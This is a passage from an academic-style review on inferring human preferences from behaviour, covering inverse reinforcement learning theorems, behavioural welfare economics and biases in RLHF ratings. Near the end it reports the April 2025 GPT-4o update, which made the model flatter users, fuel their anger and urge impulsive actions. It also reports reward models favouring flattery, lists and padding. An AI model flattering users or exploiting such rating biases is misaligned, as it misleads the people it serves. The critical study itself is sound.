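The theorems matter when a program is supposed to do better than a person at getting what she wants, because it then has to know which of her actions were mistakes. They matter little for a program that only imitates her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an imitator can use a false account of her wants as long as the account produces the right behaviour. The theorems do not show that people have no preferences, or that a program can't predict what they will do.

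Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's values or errors that her behaviour cannot establish. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Goldin and Reck already make such assumptions in their method for data-sharing. They assume that the default does not change what a customer prefers, which rules out the rational and perverse explanations in the table. They also assume that she prefers one option to the other, which rules out indifference. The two passive explanations remain, so their main estimate covers only people who choose consistently.

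### When choices can show which nudge is best

Economists found a similar limit even when the analyst knows much more. A *nudge* is a change of frame meant to help people choose better without restricting their options. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, assume that the analyst knows exactly how frames distort a person's choices. They find that whether those choices can reveal the best frame depends on the kind of distortion.

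Suppose a shopper ranks four products *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, from best to worst. A website lists two on its first page and two on its second, and some may be out of stock. She picks the best available product on the first page, turning to the second only if nothing on the first is available. When *a* and *b* are on the first page, her choices reveal that she prefers *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*. When *a* and *d* are on the first page, they reveal that she prefers *a* to *d* and *c* to *b*. Her two favourites are therefore *a* and *c*, so the best frame puts both on the first page, although the analyst hasn't learned which of the two she prefers.

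Now suppose she looks at products one at a time and takes the first that is among her top two. If those are *a* and *c*, she takes whichever she sees first, so no amount of data on her choices can show which she prefers or which order would be best for her. Benkert and Netzer prove that, if every preference has at least one frame that doesn't distort it, enough data can identify the best frame if and only if it can identify the preference.

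The woman who always keeps the default is another case where behaviour does not reveal values, because even an analyst who knows exactly how she chooses cannot tell which default, if either, is worse.

Benkert and Netzer also consider an analyst who is unsure how frames distort choices. Suppose a man picks A under one frame and B under another. On one theory, the first frame leads him to choose what he prefers and the second leads him to choose the opposite, so he prefers A. On a rival theory, the frames have the reverse effect, so he prefers B. The analyst could work out his preference from either theory alone, but if she can't rule one out, she can't learn his preference from his choices. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Dropping the theories is no better. If the analyst uses only Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation and trusts every choice, a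 frame that changes what someone picks can never count as an improvement.

Data from outside the choices can help. Benkert and Netzer suggest tracking a shopper's eyes or browsing, which could show that she never opened the second page. The analyst would still have to assume that she picks the best of the products she does see. Even when it is possible to learn her preferences, it can be slow. In the worst case, the analyst must try one fewer frame than there are possible rankings, which means 23 frames for four products and 3,628,799 for ten.

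### Learning errors from tasks with a known goal

An analyst can use tasks with a known goal to measure noise, as Ghosal and colleagues did. The analyst might also be able to use such tasks to learn systematic errors and correct for them elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents moving around a grid to reach rewards and avoid penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds of agent also made random errors.

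Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to learn how each kind of agent planned. The network then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other grids. Each method's score was the share of the maximum reward that someone could obtain by relying on its inferences.

| How the network modelled the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
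| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from perfect planning, then adjusted the planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last result is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems. The network had thousands of examples but no assumption connecting behaviour to success, and its inferences were almost worthless. Starting from perfect planning, which amounts to assuming the agents are fairly competent, raised the score to 86.4%.

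Learning the planner helped in some cases, but neural networks plan imprecisely, and this could outweigh the benefit. When an agent planned perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learned planner 86.9%. The exact calculation also beat the learned planner for all five kinds of biased agent that made no random errors, even though it ignored their biases. When the agents also made random errors, the exact calculation did much worse for most of them, scoring as low as 9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers will need to combine learning with what psychologists know about human biases, at least until neural networks plan better. They did not test the method on people.

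As with measuring passivity in paid tasks, the analyst has to assume that people make the same errors elsewhere, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. She also has to be right about what people are trying to do. People who keep A when she pays them to end up with B may have cared more about finishing quickly than about the money, in which case they made no mistake.

### How people understand each other

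People often agree when they judge what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorems apply to people too, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) suggests that people rely partly on empathy, projecting their own wants and beliefs onto others. This works well if people resemble each other, but behaviour alone can't confirm that they do.

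Successfully predicting what others will do is little evidence that these judgements are right, because the degenerate explanations make the same predictions. Agreement about the judgements is better evidence that people share a standard than that the standard is correct.

The analyst could have a program learn the standard from what people write about motives and mistakes. Armstrong points out that writing is behaviour too, so the program could explain a psychology paper the way it might explain a dishonest politician's speech, as something a rational person produced for her own purposes, without taking its content as true. He hopes that a few labelled examples, such as "this effect of an arbitrary number is a bias", would be enough for the program to interpret the rest as people do. But he also describes a pessimistic case, in which preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that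 some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. The program would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors on other cases.

### Inferring values from other values

A person's values may also be evidence about each other. De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that we can be confident a stranger does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although we have never seen him near one, because we presume he wants to stay healthy. On this account, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about.

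Suppose Miriam considers catching flu as bad as losing 100 points, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The protection is then worth 0.06 × 100, or 6 points, to her. If she dislikes the injection by 2 points, getting vaccinated is still worth 4. A program could calculate this before she faced the choice. It could also work backwards, inferring from her vaccination that she wants to avoid flu.

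De Font-Reaulx aims to extend known values to new situations, which is a different problem from separating values from errors. His method assumes that people value things as means to their ends, and the program needs to know what they believe. If Miriam were perfectly perverse, getting vaccinated would show that she wanted flu, and the rest of her values could be reversed to match without inconsistency. He also leaves open what an AI system should do for a man who values smoking only because he believes it is harmless. The system could follow what the man wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts, and knowing more about his values and beliefs would not settle which.

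### How little an analyst can assume

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak normative assumptions, combined with plenty of data, will be enough to separate values from errors. For the woman who keeps every default, three such assumptions are that she does no worse than chance, that she cares about A and B rather than about defaults, and that she is not indifferent. Together these eliminate all three degenerate explanations, but they do not help to decide between the two passive ones, which is what a policy maker would need to do. For that, the analyst has to trust some particular kind of choice, such as one the woman makes with no default and after reading the terms.

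*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes a similar trade-off. Suppose an analyst assumes only that a person learns from experience, so that the average gap between how well she does and how well she could have done shrinks towards zero. In general, the analyst can then learn which action the person prefers in each situation, but not how she ranks the other actions. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality can learn much more about her ranking, but people do not choose that way.

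We could also examine the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and she calls his bet. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and be relying on his confident manner, which suggests that he has the cards. Both explanations fit the call, though the motives are opposites in this hand. If we could read Alice's program and saw that it used the odds, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which parts of the program represented the odds and which represented Bob's manner, and the parts of a human brain are not labelled.

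## Whether there is a stable preference to recover

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot show which reward function a person has, but their theorems leave open whether she has one. Goldin and Reck's method and the program that interpreted Alice's walk both assume that the person has a preference and that something may keep her choice from reflecting it.

For some choices this assumption is hard to defend. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly.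 But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Perhaps neither is wrong, because the students had no price in mind until someone asked for one.

### Preferences formed while choosing

Psychologists including Paul Slovic, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argue that people often construct a preference while choosing, from whatever considerations the situation brings to mind. Bernheim finds this more plausible than the idea that people consult a ranking already in their heads. At any moment he may worry about money, enjoy a good wine and feel a mosquito bite itch, yet have no overall sense of how he is doing. If someone asks, he has to weigh these things on the spot, and the occasion may affect the weights he gives them.

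Suppose a man called Joe scores the snacks in a cafeteria by

*w* × pleasure + (1 − *w*) × health.

Cake gets 8 for pleasure and 2 for health, while fruit gets 2 and 7. When the cake is at the front of the counter, its taste is on his mind and *w* is 0.5, so cake beats fruit 5 to 4.5. When the fruit is at the front, *w* is 0.4 and fruit beats cake 5 to 4.4.

Error could also explain these choices. Joe would then have one weight of his own, perhaps 0.4, and the sight of cake would distract him from it. If he errs because he lacks time, attention or information, he should choose the same snack under both displays when given more of them. If instead he settles on a weight only when he looks at the counter, he may keep switching however well informed and attentive he is.

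The explanations also differ on what consistent answers mean. Joe's answers may become consistent because he has discovered a preference he had all along or, if he constructs his preferences, because he is repeating a method or sticking to his first answer. The second explanation would account for the noise experiments by Ariely and colleagues, in which people asked for more money to hear longer noises, but the amounts still depended on the first number they had considered.

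If frames work by changing the weights, they should matter most when each option is better in some respect and the overall scores are close. A stale biscuit that scores 1 for both pleasure and health loses to cake and fruit at every weight, so no display should lead Joe to take it. If he took it, he probably failed to notice something.

Someone who favours the error explanation can reply that the people in the noise experiments never corrected their mistake. To assess this reply, we need a definition of a mistake that doesn't rest only on their answers having changed with the frame.

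### The rational agent inside

Many economists define Joe's real preference as the one he would act on if he reasoned without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to work out this preference *preference purification*. Infante and colleagues argue that it depends on an assumption nobody has justified. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Joe takes whichever snack the cafeteria displays more prominently, although the display has no bearing on his interests.
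2. Sunstein and Thaler, among others, define a bad decision as one a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
3. This definition gives the cafeteria's director a standard to follow only if a Joe with all these powers would take the same snack under every display.
4. Neither psychology nor the theory of rational choice gives us a reason to expect that he would.

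If the argument is right, Joe's switching does not show that he made a mistake, and he may have no underlying preference between cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues say that purification treats Joe as if he were a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

To test the fourth step, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how each snack would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If his reasons favour fruit, he takes the fruit wherever it is placed. But his reasons may not settle how much pleasure is worth how much health. In that case he is drawn, as Joe is, to the snack at the front, and he can take it without making any error in reasoning.

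Whether this helps Joe's defence depends on how the display influences him. If he takes the cake because he never saw the fruit at the back, SuperReasoner would see it, and the effect might disappear. If Joe sees both and finds the cake more tempting because it is nearer, full attention may not change his choice. Infante and colleagues do not show how common the second situation is, but they do show that economists who assume a single correct answer have not ruled it out.

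If rationality required a ranking of every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap in his ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and an imaginary person's arbitrary ranking is not evidence of what Joe wants. The money-pump argument does not establish that requirement either. A person with gaps in her ranking can avoid losing money through a series of swaps by never exchanging anything she owns, though what she ends up with then depends entirely on what she started with.

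Infante and colleagues also object that the psychology of attention explains both of Joe's choices in the same way, so calling one of them an error adds nothing to the explanation. This objection is less persuasive, because physics explains a calculator's right and wrong answers in the same way, and the wrong ones are still errors. But we can use arithmetic to identify the calculator's errors, and Joe's critics have no equivalent standard for judging his choices between cake and fruit.

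The same difficulty affects more mathematical forms of purification. Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has answered a survey about medical gambles, but his answers conflict with expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose estimating how far he departs from the theory, for instance by giving a small probability too much weight, and then removing the departures. Infante and colleagues question what error the patient has made. If a researcher has just told him that a risk is 1%, he will correctly report it as 1%, even though he does not weigh it as the theory requires.

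They would still let the doctor use the method, provided she does not claim to have found the patient's real preferences. Similarly, an economist whose model of unemployment allows only one home per person may have to pick one address for someone who has two, but doing so does not mean she has discovered where the person really lives.

### Regret as evidence of a mistake

Hausman replied that we can often tell what matters most to a person without imagining anyone inside him. In his version of the case, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that Joe prefers the fruit and made a mistake when he took the cake.

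Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, answer that Joe may also care about small pleasures and about being spontaneous. In front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that just as much. His regret shows how he weighs things at the mirror, which is another context. Asking him which context reflects his true self would not help, because his answer may also depend on the context.

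Hausman also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that it is hard to say which method is unbiased, because people's preferences between bets can reverse when they price the bets instead of choosing between them.

Hausman's argument would be much stronger if Joe's regret did not depend on where he was or how hungry he was. A researcher could test this by asking him about the cake when he is hungry and when he is full, in the queue and at the mirror, and by asking about the days when he took fruit. If he regrets only the cake, and regrets it every time he is asked, we have good reason to think that he wants help resisting it. If he regrets either choice whenever its appeal is not on his mind, his regret gives us no such reason.

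### Welfare without an inner agent

Bernheim can accept most of this criticism, because he does not believe that Joe has a true preference to recover. If Joe understands both snacks and chooses differently under the two displays, the unambiguous choice relation does not rank them. Sugden still objects that Bernheim and Rangel's approach ranks options only when the choices that remain after removing suspect ones do not depend on context. He asks why a measure of welfare should be independent of context if people's choices are not.

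Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends Bernheim and Rangel's measure by reinterpreting what it measures. She asks what economists can measure if they want to defer to people's own views of what is good for them. One possibility is a preference that a person has but fails to act on. Joe would then be acting against his own better judgement every time a frame changed his choice, which is implausible. Another is the preference he would have under ideal conditions, but this may have little to do with him. If Thoma already knew everything that anyone has published, she might have no wish to read, but we can't infer from this whether reading is good for her now. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) likewise finds no explicit agreement on what purified preferences are supposed to be.

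Thoma proposes starting with people's desires about the attributes of the options, such as taste, health and cost. People construct preferences from these desires when they have to choose, and they can do so badly. Suppose a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids a mince pie because she doesn't know it is meat-free. Her choice is a mistake by her own standards, even if she had no ranking of the snacks before choosing. This answers an objection by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who argue that if people have no preferences before they choose, economists have no standard for judging their choices.

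On this account, Joe's desires for pleasure and health may be too vague to settle how he should trade one against the other. Each of his choices is then a permissible way of weighing them, and economists are right to leave cake and fruit unranked. If he never picks liquorice, wherever the cafeteria puts it, it probably satisfies his desires less well than the other snacks on every permissible weighing. Thoma adds that economists should also leave options unranked when they lack clear evidence of a mistake, because someone who wants to defer to people should need strong grounds for overruling them.

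This seems the best of the replies, but it depends on seeing Joe choose under enough different frames. In a cafeteria that always puts the cake at the front, *w* is always 0.5 and Joe always takes the cake. An analyst with no other data would rank cake above fruit, although another permissible weighing favours fruit. Thoma also concedes that correcting the vegetarian's choice is still paternalistic. If we respect people's judgements about what they want even when those judgements are bad for them, it is not obvious why we should overrule their judgements about how to get it.

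### Valuing opportunity instead

*Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) describes two principles of standard welfare economics that conflict when a person's choices vary with context. The first is that what is better for her does not depend on the context, and the second is that her choices show what is better for her. If Joe takes cake under one display and fruit under another, an economist who accepts the second principle has to say that what is better for Joe changes with the display. An economist who accepts the first has to overrule at least one of his choices or decline to draw a conclusion.

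Sugden instead ranks menus rather than the snacks on them. His *opportunity criterion* counts a change as an improvement if a person keeps all her old options and gains new ones. If the cafeteria adds yoghurt and still offers cake and fruit, Joe is better off by this criterion, whatever he takes and however often he changes his mind. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that opportunity comes before welfare in his theory. He belongs to the social contract tradition, which holds that economists should show each citizen that a proposal is in her interest, not advise a planner on how to improve her life. Citizens who know that context affects their choices may still want the government to respect those choices.

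The criterion is of little use in the cases that started the argument. Moving the cake to the back does not change what Joe can have, so the director cannot use the criterion to decide where to put the cake. The criterion also cannot rank a menu of cake and fruit against one of yoghurt and fruit. Thoma points out that it is therefore not clearly more useful than Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, which is also incomplete.

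A person may also want fewer options. Beth, who took a detour to avoid the donut shop, might be glad if it closed, but Sugden's criterion would count its closing as a loss to her. Sugden could reply that she remains free to take the longer route and may want a donut another day. This is a good reason not to close the shop on her behalf, but a weaker reason to think that she loses something if it closes. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction but argues that it takes too little from psychology. Self-determination theory, which the article draws on, holds that people need to feel autonomous and competent and to have ties to others, but having more options doesn't guarantee any of these.

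### Asking people to reconsider

If a person breaks a rule of consistent choice and corrects herself when she notices, her first choice looks like a mistake by her own standards. The statistician Leonard Savage reported doing this in 1954. The French economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage picked 1 and 4, which together break such a rule. He corrected himself after rewriting the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

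| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he thought they should not affect his choice. For the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4. He decided he preferred $500,000 for certain to a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

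Savage could also have become consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Infante and colleagues note that he resolved the inconsistency by considering his preference in a third choice, between the certain sum and the 10 in 11 chance. He may have felt surer about that preference, but nothing shows that it was the right one to rely on.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people react as Savage did. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules of choice. One rule says that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are available. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Any decision could determine their pay, so they had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with. Participants also saw a reversed version of each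 rule, such as one that picks B when you would have picked A. They accepted the ordinary rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time, so most were not just accepting every rule.

The participants then made 33 choices between gambles. In a typical violation, someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but choose the $6 gamble when the $7 one was not offered. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

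Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each choice that conflicted with a rule they had accepted. Participants could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. In 47% of cases they changed their gambles to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule and kept their gambles, and in 37% they remained inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in the 47% as mistakes. They had described the conflicts in neutral language and had not made either revision the default. Participants also dropped the reversed rules much more readily than the ordinary ones, so they were not just following whatever rule was on the screen.

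Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, are not convinced. The absurd reversed rules may have made the ordinary ones look better. The abstract presentation also gave participants no reason to reject a rule. And because only people who had accepted a rule could revise the choices that broke it, someone who rejected a rule and then deliberately broke it did not count. Herweg and colleagues removed the reversed rules, called the others "choice assistants", and let all 237 participants reconsider everything. They also chose gambles that people might have a reason to get "wrong", such as these:

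| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and B only 58%, so a standard rule called dominance favours A. In the last column, though, a person who took A gets nothing and sees that B would have paid €30. Someone who would hate that might sensibly take B.

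On average, participants accepted 61% of the four rules in this experiment. Support was 83% for dominance but only 40% for the rule that a payoff common to both gambles should not affect the choice, which is essentially the rule that changed Savage's mind. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82% had accepted a version of that rule. Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the participant in the end accepted the rule and followed it, and as intentional if the participant rejected the rule and still broke it. Of the violations that fitted either description, about 70% were intentional and the rest were mistakes. For dominance, intentional violations and mistakes were about equally common.

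These figures have a bias of their own. A participant who rejected a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing was counted as having broken it intentionally, even if she was only tired of the experiment, while changing nothing could never count as correcting a mistake. The gambles were also likely to provoke regret. The two experiments differed in so many ways that we cannot tell which difference produced the opposite results. Together, though, they suggest that how researchers ask people to reconsider can matter a great deal.

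### When second thoughts are good evidence

People may revise a choice because they noticed a mistake, because they want to please the experimenter, or because the new screen drew their attention to something else. These reasons are hard to separate. In a short online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to revise their gambles to follow the rule. They may have made more mistakes in the first place or been easier to sway.

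Studies that mention no rule are less open to the objection that they pressured participants. Herweg and colleagues review several in which people saw their choices again or answered the same questions over several rounds, including work by Breig and Feldman and by Crosetto and Gaudeul. Overall, people's choices moved closer to expected utility theory, which is reasonable evidence that some of the original violations were slips. But when Humphrey and Kruse gave participants situation-specific arguments against their own earlier choices, the participants often kept those choices. Both results fit the view that people make slips and also have reasons for breaking the rules.

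A better test would give randomly chosen groups different arguments, some for the rule and some against it, and ask everyone again a month later. If people made the same choice whichever arguments they had heard, it would be hard to attribute their agreement to how the experimenter had asked. If each group followed the arguments it had heard, their reconsidered choices would still depend on framing. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory sessions took about an hour and those of Herweg and colleagues about 90 minutes, so neither experiment can show whether the revisions lasted.

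Even a lasting revision may not reveal a preference the person already had. The participant who picked the $10 gamble from three and the $6 gamble from two can follow the rule by taking either one both times. If she decides on the $10 gamble, she may have discovered that she liked it better all along, or she may have made up her mind for the first time. An adviser has good reason to follow her new choice in both cases, but it shows that she was wrong before only in the first case.

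### Where a stable preference is well supported

The evidence of a stable preference is strongest when options differ only in something the person clearly wants more of or less of. Infante and colleagues accept that consumers would rather pay less for the same electricity. Many people don't pick the cheapest supplier when energy tariffs are complicated, and it is uncontroversial to call this a mistake. The same is true of shoppers who forget about sales tax, and of people who chose the worse combination of Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets.

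A stable preference is also plausible when a person makes the same choice under very different frames, including when she is well informed and has had time to think. She can have such a preference even if she has no stable price for either option. The students' offers for a keyboard varied with their social security numbers, but nearly all of them valued it above a trackball.

The evidence for a stable preference is much weaker when people have to trade one good thing against another and the options are close, as with Joe's snacks. It is also weak for exact prices of unfamiliar goods and for how much risk someone wants to take. But a preference can be firm at the extremes and unsettled in between. A student who has no fixed price for a coffee mug may still refuse to sell it for 20 cents and gladly sell it for $50.

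## Human ratings used to train AI systems

Chatbot developers often have to learn from the less settled kind of preference. They ask people which of two answers is better, though both may be decent and each may be better in some respect. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they use these choices to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the chatbot's training.

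### Where an irrelevant influence enters

The order of the two answers and the rater's tiredness are frames because they are part of the rating situation. Length, formatting, tone and flattery are properties of the answers themselves, so a developer who wants to ignore them has to argue that they influence raters' choices but should not count.

The two kinds of influence affect training differently. Suppose a rater adds a point to the score of whichever answer she reads first. Under the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, she picks the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time. But if the developer puts each answer first half the time, each wins half its comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores them equally.

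Order still distorts the ratings somewhat when one answer is better. If A is really a point better than B, she picks it 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average, 69%, corresponds to a lead of only 0.8 points. With random order, A's lead therefore looks smaller than it is, but it does not reverse.

Now suppose the rater adds a point for every extra 100 words. Shuffling the order of the answers does not remove this bias, because the longer answer gets the extra points in either position. A reward model trained on her ratings therefore learns to add those points too.

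### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

Raters may prefer long answers because they are more complete, so ordinary ratings don't show whether raters value length itself. To isolate such features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each new answer without the exaggeration, so that it had written both versions in each pair. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority judgment. Four reward models and three AI judges scored the same pairs.

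The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. AI judges preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time.

The reward models favored these features more than people did, even though they had learned from human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Perhaps better answers used lists more often, in which case a reward model could learn to reward lists even if the raters cared only about content. The correlations in the rewritten pairs fit this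 explanation. The exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). But different people rated the training data and the rewritten pairs, so the original raters may have liked these features more.

There is less evidence about confident tone. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that voters may rely on length, tone or formatting, and that some may not read both answers. It does not measure the effect of tone. The jargon test is the closest substitute, since technical language can make an answer sound expert, but an answer can also sound confident in plain words.

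### Tired raters and repeated questions

The evidence on fatigue comes from very small groups. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at first, and between 1.7 and 1.9 times by the sixth or seventh batch. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement between raters fell fastest in the same late batches. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality also declined over long sessions of comparing answers, but more slowly when raters could record hesitation. With only five raters per format, differences between individuals could explain the slower decline.

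Repeating a comparison shows how stable people's preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called that answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", though the second figure comes from only 29 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" cases. This gives a clearer signal but leaves out the close comparisons, where frames are likely to matter most.

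### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

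In OpenAI's tests before the release, the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. That response was poor evidence about sycophancy, because if users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, they will also favour the flattering version in a test of whether they like the model.

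OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If a user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that praises her business plan, the rating records her enjoyment of the answer but not the regret she may feel once the plan fails.

The raters in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues did not favour flattery, but they were reading praise addressed to an imaginary user. ChatGPT's users were rating praise of themselves, which may explain the difference. We can't tell how much of the increase in flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed.

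### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Some raters may have no underlying preference that an irrelevant influence could distort. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A constructed preference, by contrast, at least reflects considerations that matter to the person.

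Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for both in two sets of ratings: PRISM, in which people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score how harmful a request is, from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

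Both figures depend heavily on which pairs are included. With the same similarity threshold, a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gives 54.9%. In PluriHarms, the software's matches came from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs deserved different scores. In one pair, the first request is for ways to win the trust of children under 12, and the second is for ways to win the trust of teenagers aged 14 to 16. A rater who scores the first request 20 points higher may be making a sensible distinction, but the 35.7% figure includes her as inconsistent.

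The other three pairs are a better test of framing because one researcher judged that the items in each pair differed only in wording. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

| Pair judged equivalent | Average scores | Differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
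| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

One person scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The average also differed by 15 points between the reactor wordings, which suggests a systematic effect. In the app pair, large changes in both directions nearly cancelled out, as they would if people were answering carelessly. No one in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so we can't tell how many of these gaps would have appeared if the wording had stayed the same. It is also debatable whether the paired requests are equivalent. One app request asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps, which a careful rater might consider more dangerous.

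Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. Classifying the cases by hand, they called 25 non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

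The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often. The classification relies on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 reversals on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them. But a rater may have been scoring the greeting in light of the conversation around it.

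### What removing inconsistent raters assumes

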